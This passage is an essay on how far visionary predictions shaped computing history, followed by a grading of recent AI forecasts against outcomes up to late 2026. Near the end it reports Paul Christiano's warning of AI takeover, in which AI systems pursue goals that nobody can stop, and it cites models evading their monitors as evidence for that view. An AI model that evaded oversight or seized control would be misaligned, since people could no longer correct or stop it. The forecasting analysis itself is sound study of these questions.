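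Licklider's choice of people may have mattered more. Robert Taylor, his co-author in 1968, wrote in the preface to Digital Equipment Corporation's memorial volume that Licklider's grants laid the foundation for early graduate programmes in computer science at Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford. Taylor was a friend and admirer, but the programmes are well documented. Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* explains that ARPA also let each director choose the next. Licklider picked Ivan Sutherland, Sutherland picked Taylor, and Taylor brought in Larry Roberts. As a result, people who shared much of Licklider's outlook controlled the budget for a decade.

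### Engelbart's laboratory

A small Air Force grant had supported Engelbart's work since 1959. In *Workstation History and the Augmented Knowledge Workshop* (1986), he recalls that one agency turned him down in 1961 because Palo Alto was too far from the centres of computer expertise for him to find programmers. He had a proposal ready when Licklider took office, and he had a contract by early 1963.

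Engelbart wanted a computer of his own, but as a condition of the contract Licklider asked him to use the System Development Corporation's time-shared machine, hundreds of miles away in Santa Monica. The first year produced little, and Licklider's further support would not cover both a small staff and a computer. Taylor, then at NASA, saved the project with an unexpected grant. Licklider's vision had the budget behind it, and for a year it hindered Engelbart's. Kita concludes that Licklider's instructions slowed Engelbart down.

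By 1968 Engelbart's group had a system in which up to twelve people at screens could edit text, follow links between documents and point with a mouse. He demonstrated it on 9 December at a computer conference in San Francisco, using a computer 30 miles away. His team leased two video links to connect the sites, with dishes on both buildings and on a truck parked on a mountain between them. Engelbart later called the 90-minute demonstration a gamble and "possibly an outright misuse of research funding".

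Smithsonian Magazine's *How Douglas Engelbart Invented the Future* reports that engineers who attended the demonstration said they were awestruck but that nothing they saw was related to their jobs. The demonstration proved that such a system could work, but it didn't persuade most of the audience to want one.

The ideas of Engelbart's laboratory spread mainly through people who left. In 1970 Xerox, the copier company, opened a research centre in Palo Alto, and Taylor joined to build up its computing research. Bardini and Friedewald (2002), in *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory*, report that several of Engelbart's most experienced colleagues moved there in 1970 and 1971, including Bill English, who had made the 1968 demonstration work. Xerox's researchers kept the mouse, put ease of use first and gave each person a separate computer, the Alto, in 1973. Apple's Macintosh of 1984 drew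 on their work.

Meanwhile Engelbart's own laboratory declined. He had volunteered to run an information centre for the ARPANET, hoping that its users would adopt his whole system, but they mostly wanted a reference library, and simpler e-mail programs became more popular than his. In 1972 he made his staff attend weekly discussion groups, which exposed deep discontent with his leadership. ARPA stopped its funding in 1974, according to Bardini and Friedewald. Engelbart says the funding ended in 1977, the year his institute sold the system, but agrees that from 1974 the money increasingly served other organisations' aims.

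Engelbart helped to bring about the graphical computer but not the trained teams he had forecast, although the same people worked on both ideas, with much of the same funding.

### From a joke to the ARPANET

In April 1963, Licklider sent the researchers he funded a memo addressed to members of the "Intergalactic Computer Network". Technics History's *ARPANET Part 1 The Inception* (2019) credits his imagination as the source of the idea for the ARPANET. Licklider claimed less in Pelkey's *Interview of Joseph Carl Robnett (J.C.R.) Licklider* (2016), recorded in 1988. He explained that the name was deliberately grandiose because nobody expected to build such a network soon, and that getting time-sharing to work took all their effort.

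Taylor started the ARPANET project in 1966 with about $1 million. Kita argues that Taylor did so independently of Licklider's plan, because he wanted to connect the communities that had formed around separate time-shared computers. Roberts designed the network without a centre, whereas Licklider had imagined a few large machines serving many users.

Yet Roberts said that talking to Licklider at a conference in November 1964 had turned him towards networks. Licklider could not remember the conversation well enough to confirm this when Pelkey read him the statement. The conversation had limited effect in any case, since Roberts at first refused the ARPANET job, preferring computer graphics. The network began working in late 1969, and Engelbart's laboratory was its second site. Licklider had helped to cause it by persuading and appointing people, using little of his own budget.

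### The brain and the Web

In *Weaving the Web* (1999), Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, traces part of his inspiration to a conversation with his father during his schooldays. His father was reading about the brain, looking for ways to make computers connect ideas as people do. Computers kept information in rigid hierarchies and couldn't easily link one thing to another at random, as the brain does. In 1980, at the physics laboratory CERN, Berners-Lee wrote a program to record such links for his own use. He proposed a larger system in 1989 because CERN's staff turned over quickly and took their knowledge with them.

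The analogy helped Berners-Lee think of the design, but it does not explain why the Web succeeded. The American writer Ted Nelson, who coined the word "hypertext" in the 1960s, had also wanted to link the world's documents. His system, Xanadu, was meant to keep links from breaking and to pay authors whenever others quoted them. The software company Autodesk funded it from 1988 to 1992 without getting a finished product. Berners-Lee allowed one-way links that could break, so anyone could add a page without permission, and CERN gave the software away in 1993.

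Licklider had noticed the same pattern at IBM, where he worked after leaving ARPA. He recalled that IBM's main time-sharing system was late and sold perhaps two copies, while another about a tenth of its size sold dozens. He concluded that the least ambitious design often wins because it is the only one anyone finishes.

### Visions that had backing and failed

If money and authority were enough to make a vision come true, two other well-supported projects should have succeeded.

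Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, applied cybernetics to organisations. He wanted a firm to work like a nervous system, in which lower levels handle most problems and pass up only those they cannot solve. In 1971 Fernando Flores, an official in Salvador Allende's socialist government, invited Beer to Chile to help run the companies the state was taking over.

Their project, Cybersyn, had four parts. A telex network carried daily figures from factories to Santiago. Software looked for unusual changes, such as a jump in absences, and was meant to warn the factory before anyone above it. A simulator would let officials test policies on a model of the economy. The fourth part was a six-sided room where officials would meet, with seven swivel chairs that had buttons in the armrests for calling up charts.

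The telex network proved useful in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike and the government used it to direct the few trucks still running. By May 1973, according to the historian Eden Medina, about a quarter of the nationalised firms had joined the system to some degree. The simulator remained experimental. The room existed only as a prototype, and officials never governed from it. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project.

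Cybersyn showed that a poor country could collect economic data quickly with old equipment. A coup stopped the project with Beer's larger claim still untested, so it is poor evidence that his idea could not work. But by then Chile was suffering from shortages, runaway inflation and political conflict, which better factory figures could not have cured.

Japan's Fifth Generation project had a fairer trial. In 1982 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year programme to build computers that would reason, converse and translate by carrying out huge numbers of logical steps in parallel. The government spent about $400 million, or $40 million a year, slightly less than Licklider's $14 million in 1980s money.

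The researchers built fast parallel machines for logic programs, but hardly anyone bought that kind of computer, because ordinary processors were improving quickly and cost much less. Their speed did not enable them to converse or translate either, since the programs still depended on rules and facts that people had to write. Although the forecast did not come true, the announcement alarmed other governments, and both the United States and Britain started large computing programmes in 1983.

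### Ideas with several inventors

If several people had the same idea separately, it would probably have appeared without any one of them. Packet switching is the clearest case. It breaks a message into short blocks that travel separately through a network and are reassembled at the other end. Paul Baran developed the idea at RAND in the early 1960s for a network that could survive a nuclear attack, and published a paper on it in 1964. Donald Davies, at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, arrived at it in 1965 because he wanted to connect people to computers cheaply. Licklider knew of Baran's eleven volumes on the subject, but thought ARPA's network planners learned of them only around 1967 or 1968.

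Time-sharing is less clear-cut. Licklider told Aspray and Norberg that he had probably first heard of it from a young Briton who spoke at a Paris meeting around 1960. Yet Kita found the idea in a manuscript Licklider wrote in 1957, two years before John McCarthy's well-known MIT memo on the subject. McCarthy could not remember whether the two had discussed it by then. Anyone who used an expensive computer directly could see the waste, so several people may have thought of it independently.

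Hypertext's developers drew partly on shared sources. In 1945 the American engineer Vannevar Bush published an article describing a desk that would store documents on microfilm and link them by association, and Engelbart read it that year. The Computer History Museum treats Nelson's version as independent. Berners-Lee wrote that he knew of none of these forerunners when he began thinking about links.

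This weakens the case that any single vision was necessary, but an idea with several inventors can still go unbuilt. AT&T, which ran the American telephone system, would not build Baran's network, and he had no money to build it himself. Licklider joked that the company's attitude was "When there's a time for networks we'll know about it." Because willing funders were rarer than ideas, Taylor and Roberts may have influenced when a large network appeared more than any visionary did.

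These writers also influenced the form that public computer networks took. In the 1980s, France's telephone authority gave millions of households small terminals, called Minitel, for services such as directories and train booking. People there went online without the ARPANET's descendants, but the authority controlled the network. Without these writers, somebody would probably still have connected the public to computers, though perhaps not through an open internet.

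### How much to discount

A correct prediction can be weaker evidence of good judgement when the writer can help to make it come true. Suppose writers with good judgement get a certain kind of prediction right 60 per cent of the time, and writers with poor judgement 20 per cent. A reader who starts out thinking the two kinds of writer equally likely should, after one success, put the chance of good judgement at 60/(60 + 20), or 75 per cent. If the writers can also pay for the research, and this raises the two rates to 80 and 50 per cent, the chance after one success is 80/(80 + 50), or about 62 per cent. After one failure it is 29 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for writers without money. These figures are invented, but a success is weaker evidence whenever money helps poor guesses more than good ones.

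Licklider's forecast of shared computers should lose the most credit for foresight, because engineers were already building them and he then paid for more. His forecast of a network of thinking centres should lose less, since his own office did not build it. Most of his dated predictions were late, even though he had the means to hurry several of his predictions along. He told Pelkey that he had not known in the 1960s how much longer it takes to build a system than to imagine one.

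Wiener, Ashby, Good and Teilhard de Chardin had no comparable budgets to help make their predictions come true, so their successes need little discounting. Wiener's warnings raise the opposite problem, because people who heed a warning may prevent the event and make the warning look mistaken. His prediction that machines would pursue badly stated goals is more impressive because it came true even though AI researchers knew of the danger and were trying to avoid it.

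Even a fully self-fulfilling forecast is good evidence of feasibility, because funding cannot achieve what is out of reach at the time. The Fifth Generation project, for example, could not build computers that held conversations. Licklider had a practical rule for testing feasibility early. He reckoned that computers gave twice the value for money every two years, so research on a product planned for eight years ahead needed a machine 16 times better than its eventual users could afford when the research began. Engelbart's first large-screen workstation cost over $100,000 in 1964, too much to sell to offices. It showed that people could work that way, but not whether they would choose to once the price fell.

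## How are today's qualitative AI forecasts faring?

People still write long descriptions of AI's future, and four of the best known date from 2021 to 2025. In "What 2026 Looks Like" (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, described the next five years as a story. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in "Situational Awareness" (2024) that machines could do the work of AI researchers by 2027. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is another story, in which AI takes over its own development. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that society would absorb AI slowly, as it did electricity. Graders have already checked the first three in some detail.

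### A story written in 2021

Kokotajlo wrote his story in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He described what he thought was most likely to happen in 2022, assumed it had happened, and then did the same for 2023. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he asked at each point what the obvious next step would be. Once a program can predict text, developers can train it to write text as a chatbot. They can then train the chatbot to write notes to itself and search the web before it answers. After that, several copies can call one another and check one another's work, an arrangement he called a bureaucracy.

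Developers took these steps in roughly that order and close to the years he gave. He predicted that the exciting work in 2025 would be in making models run longer before answering, and that the age of the AI assistant would begin in 2026. He thinks he was lucky with the exact years.

He wrongly expected agents to be trained on games such as Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, but developers mostly used problems in mathematics, coding and web research. He now says he should have worked out the business case, because following a video game requires processing many images, and the ability to play games would earn little.

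His social forecasts did worse. He expected a flood of AI propaganda and censorship to drive America's political camps onto separate technology by 2026. He concedes that he "basically missed this", though he is unsure how much hidden propaganda exists, since people who run bot networks do not publish their results. He had assumed that technology companies would keep moderating in ways that angered conservatives, but several changed sides. He also expected new factories to end the chip shortage in 2024, but it got worse.

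*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) scored 35 of his predictions by Arb's rubric. The grader gave full marks to 7 of 9 predictions for 2022, 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024, so accuracy fell further from 2021. The predictions averaged 1.43 points out of 2, compared with 0.82 for Asimov's, though Asimov was looking 36 years ahead on average. The grader spent about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. The technical predictions seemed more accurate than the social ones, and most of the errors about what AI could do were underestimates.

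### Adding up the trends

Aschenbrenner estimated that the computing power used in training was growing roughly threefold a year, and that better algorithms added about as much again. Together, these would multiply effective computing power by about ten each year, or 10,000 between 2023 and 2027. He also expected large gains from giving models tools and letting them work as agents. He argued that this would produce a leap as big as the one from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023, which would make AGI plausible by 2027.

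A two-year scorecard, *Situational Awareness* (2026), marked three of Aschenbrenner's main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong and the others as open or too early to grade. The wrong one was that models anyone can download would fade as the leading companies guarded their methods. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that by December 2026 the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only about three months behind the best closed models. This matters because the rest of Aschenbrenner's argument relied on America keeping a lead over China.

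He underestimated investment, forecasting $520 billion for 2026 when spending is on course for $650 billion to $700 billion, according to *The AI people have been right a lot* (Matthews, 2026). Matthews is a former journalist who once dismissed worries about advanced AI and now works for a grant-maker that funds research on its risks.

On the scorecard, revenue was well behind Aschenbrenner's sketch of about $100 billion a year. By July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at that rate, though neither was alone, so whether revenue is still behind depends on whether his figure applies to one company or several. He also got no credit on the scorecard for predicting a shocking leap in quality. Models reached the test scores he expected, but most people did not find the change as sudden as he had described.

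### A scenario graded by its authors

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI speeds up its research. In 2027 its models automate all coding and then become superintelligent, meaning far better than people at almost everything. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the companies race on and one in which they slow down. The title misled many readers. The authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their median dates, by which they gave even odds, were somewhat later.

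In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the early part of their own scenario. They divided actual progress on each measure by predicted progress and found that progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's speed. In July they raised this to about 75 per cent. The scenario, published in April 2025, places its climax in 2027, 21 to 33 months later. At 65 per cent speed, that becomes about 32 to 51 months, or December 2027 to mid-2029. At 75 per cent, it becomes 28 to 44 months, or August 2027 to December 2028.

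The calculation assumes that everything slips by the same proportion, but it does not. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, the scenario predicted a score of 85 per cent by mid-2025, and the best model scored 74.5. Revenue grew faster than predicted. The scenario had the leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

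Most of the qualitative claims for 2025 held up. The scenario predicted that personal assistants would struggle to find users, that coding agents would start to change programming, and that agents would often bungle tasks in practice. Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that some of their correct predictions were easy, including a passage on how companies train models that was already true when they published it. They also say they overestimated the leading company's advantage over its rivals, which they had put at three to nine months and now put at two months or less. The scenario had the Chinese government merging the country's main AI projects in mid-2026, but there is no public sign that it has.

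Forecasters who grade their own predictions tend to be lenient, as Kurzweil's score of 86 per cent for himself showed. These forecasters also graded themselves, but they published each verdict beside the original wording, so readers can dispute any judgement.

### The argument for slow change

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a better AI model changes little until hospitals, courts and firms reorganise their work, which happens only as fast as people can adapt. Factories similarly took decades to benefit from electric motors, because owners first had to rearrange buildings designed around a single steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

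So far the evidence mostly supports them, since AI has had no large effect on employment or output. The exception is spending on AI itself, which has raised output. American growth reached an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, partly because of investment in AI, as Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). But people have taken up AI much faster than they took up electric motors, and companies pay far more for it than most forecasters expected.

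The essay also predicts, more specifically, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on standard questions. This puts the prediction in serious doubt, although equalling the best forecasters is not the same as clearly outperforming them.

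The broader thesis has become harder to test. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 lecture to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said the framework is correct unless there is a discontinuity, for example one caused by AI that improves itself. Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* forecast such a discontinuity, so this exception removes most of the claim's disagreement with them.

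A note Narayanan posted in September makes a prediction that is easier to test. It predicts no sudden break even if AI does every task in most office jobs, because people will still do the work between tasks that nobody can specify. The note cites software as a precedent. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they ship products only moderately faster and still employ engineers.

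### What the numerical forecasters got wrong

Numerical forecasts are easier to grade, and several groups made them for the same years. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience of AI. Half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, which made the group far more bullish than the public.

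| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2%, then 24% during the survey | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems (expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software faults | 55%, then 71.7% during the survey | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
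| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast was close on most of the tests, but it was about half the true figure for revenue and three times the true figure for public concern. The starting figure for revenue was out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that a more recent one would have closed only part of the gap.

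Forecasters outside this enthusiastic group expected slower progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with events. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, a writer on AI, expected faster progress than most of his fellow panellists. In August 2025 he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32 per cent by the end of 2026, but the score passed this figure within months and reached 94 per cent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

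Todd blames part of his error on adding where he should have multiplied. If a score has gone from 2 to 4 per cent, someone who adds will expect 10 per cent to become 12, while someone who doubles will expect 20. Doubling worked better, at least until scores approached 100 per cent.

Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had given a 7 per cent chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

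### Too early then, too late now

AI forecasts have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. In the 1960s, Simon and Good expected thinking machines decades too soon. The researchers of 2024 expected a mathematical breakthrough 28 years later than it happened. Experts also underestimated AI in 2022, when they expected it to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, according to Gizmodo. It reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

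Some forecasts have expected progress too soon. *2025 in AI predictions* lists a forecast that a model would score 75 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test across many academic subjects, by the end of 2025. The best score by then was about 37 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 74.2 per cent, with tools. Kokotajlo told Collier that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had expected AGI by now.

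Whether forecasts are too high or too low seems to depend on the subject. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) covers 69 questions on which forecasters competed for prizes. The forecasters underestimated test scores and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers, and the errors roughly cancelled out. In the later forecasts, people again tended to expect too little from models on tests, and some expected too much from chip factories, propaganda and public opinion. Revenue is an exception, a social outcome that nearly everyone underestimated.

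The two periods are also not strictly comparable. Simon and Good predicted machines that would match people in general, based on a handful of programs, while recent forecasters mostly predicted scores on particular tests, based on several years of earlier scores. Nobody has yet shown that a modern forecast date for human-level AI was too early or too late, unless that date has already passed.

### Forecasts that remain open

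On 9 November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI from human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By his definition, quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), AI systems would be pursuing goals and deciding what happens on Earth, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the US military. He put the chance at about even if development goes ahead as fast as possible. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he estimated the risk over the next year at nearer 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. He was speaking for himself, not for the board.

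A takeover by November 2029 would confirm that the risk was real, but the absence of one would be weaker evidence against it. If one forecaster gives a 50 per cent chance and another 2 per cent, a reader who trusts them equally now should trust the second about twice as much if nothing happens, because 0.98 is roughly twice 0.5. That is a modest shift after three years. If governments force a slowdown, the 50 per cent estimate will not have been tested.

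Earlier evidence could help. The superintelligence estimate can be checked in November 2027, and a year of rapid progress without anything close to superintelligence would count somewhat against Christiano's view. So would much stronger models whose misbehavior testers can reliably catch. Models that evade their monitors, or that make each new generation arrive sooner, would support his view. He said that recent months had brought roughly what one would expect to see shortly before a disaster. That would be stronger evidence if he had listed the signs in advance.

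Several other forecasts are waiting for their dates:

- Aschenbrenner's AGI by 2027 fails if, at the end of that year, companies still need people for most of the work of AI research.
- AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The milestone arrives when a leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. No company has to make that choice, so the scorer will have to infer what it would prefer.
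- In 2022 superforecasters gave a 50 per cent chance of advanced AI by 2060 and thought very powerful AI by 2030 very unlikely, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. The second judgement is the one at risk soon.
- A more recent panel of experts, also reported by Gizmodo, expects AI to assist in 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030 and to provide daily companionship for about 15 per cent of adults. Surveys could settle both.
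- Narayanan's prediction about office jobs has no deadline. It would fail if AI took over the tasks in most such jobs and output or unemployment then jumped within a year or two.

### How far a short record reaches

Five years of results can rule out forecasts whose dates have passed and show which forecasters judge the pace of progress better, but they are a weaker guide to disputes about the 2030s and beyond. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as people who expected them later. Both groups could predict the next year's test scores while disagreeing about what would follow from them.

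So far, GDP figures also fit both views. Todd and Kokotajlo think AI may transform the economy soon, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change. But all of them expected little effect on GDP by 2026, and little has appeared. Their predictions diverge mainly after AI can do most of its own research.

Counting successes can also exaggerate the evidence. Many of Kokotajlo's correct predictions follow from a single bet, that language models would keep improving and that developers would turn them into agents, and nineteen successes that follow from one bet are weaker evidence than nineteen independent ones. Survivorship bias also affects his essay, since few people have gone back to grade the other forecasts of 2021.

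After being wrong in 2015, Matthews now sensibly considers strange predictions from people who foresaw the rise of AI, though he still doubts many of them, such as economic growth of 30 per cent a year. Kokotajlo points out that his first story covered the steps from text prediction to agents, and that *AI 2027* has to get more and larger steps right. Nobody yet knows how quickly forecasting skill declines as predictions extend over more and larger steps, even for the AI forecasters that Alexander describes.

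| Claim | Kind | Verdict | Did other specialists expect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2021: models will work through long notes to themselves before answering | Mechanism | Hit | Few |
| Kokotajlo, 2021: developers will train agents largely on games | Mechanism | Miss | Some |
| Kokotajlo, 2021: the age of AI assistants will begin in 2026 | Date | Hit | Few |
| Kokotajlo, 2021: new factories will ease the chip shortage in 2024 | Date | Miss | Some |
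| Kokotajlo, 2021: AI propaganda will help split the internet into political camps | Consequence | Miss | Yes, many feared propaganda |
| Kokotajlo, 2021: AI will not speed up GDP growth by 2026 | Consequence | Hit, apart from spending on AI itself | Yes |
| Aschenbrenner: AGI by 2027 | Date | Unscorable until the end of 2027 | Few |
| Aschenbrenner: $520 billion of AI investment in 2026 | Consequence | Partial hit, since the real figure is higher | Few |
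| Aschenbrenner: AI revenue of about $100 billion a year by 2026 | Date | Partial hit, for two companies together | Few |
| Aschenbrenner: downloadable models will fade | Consequence | Miss | Some |
| *AI 2027*: agents in 2025 will be impressive but unreliable | Capability | Hit | Yes |
| *AI 2027*: one company will lead its rivals by three to nine months | Consequence | Miss | Unclear |
| *AI 2027*: the leading company will earn $38 billion a year by September 2026 | Date | Miss, since it was too low | Few expected so much |
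| *AI 2027*: AI will become superintelligent during 2027 | Date | Unscorable until the end of 2027 | Few |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: institutions will set the pace of economic change | Mechanism | Partial hit, since use and revenue grew fast | Yes, many economists |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: AI will not clearly outperform trained people at forecasting | Capability | Partial hit, since AI now equals the best of them | Some |
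| Narayanan: automating every task in most office jobs will bring no sudden break | Consequence | Unscorable, since the condition is unmet | Some |
| Christiano: a high risk of AI takeover within three years | Consequence | Unscorable until November 2029, and then only weakly | Some, though he is at the worried end |
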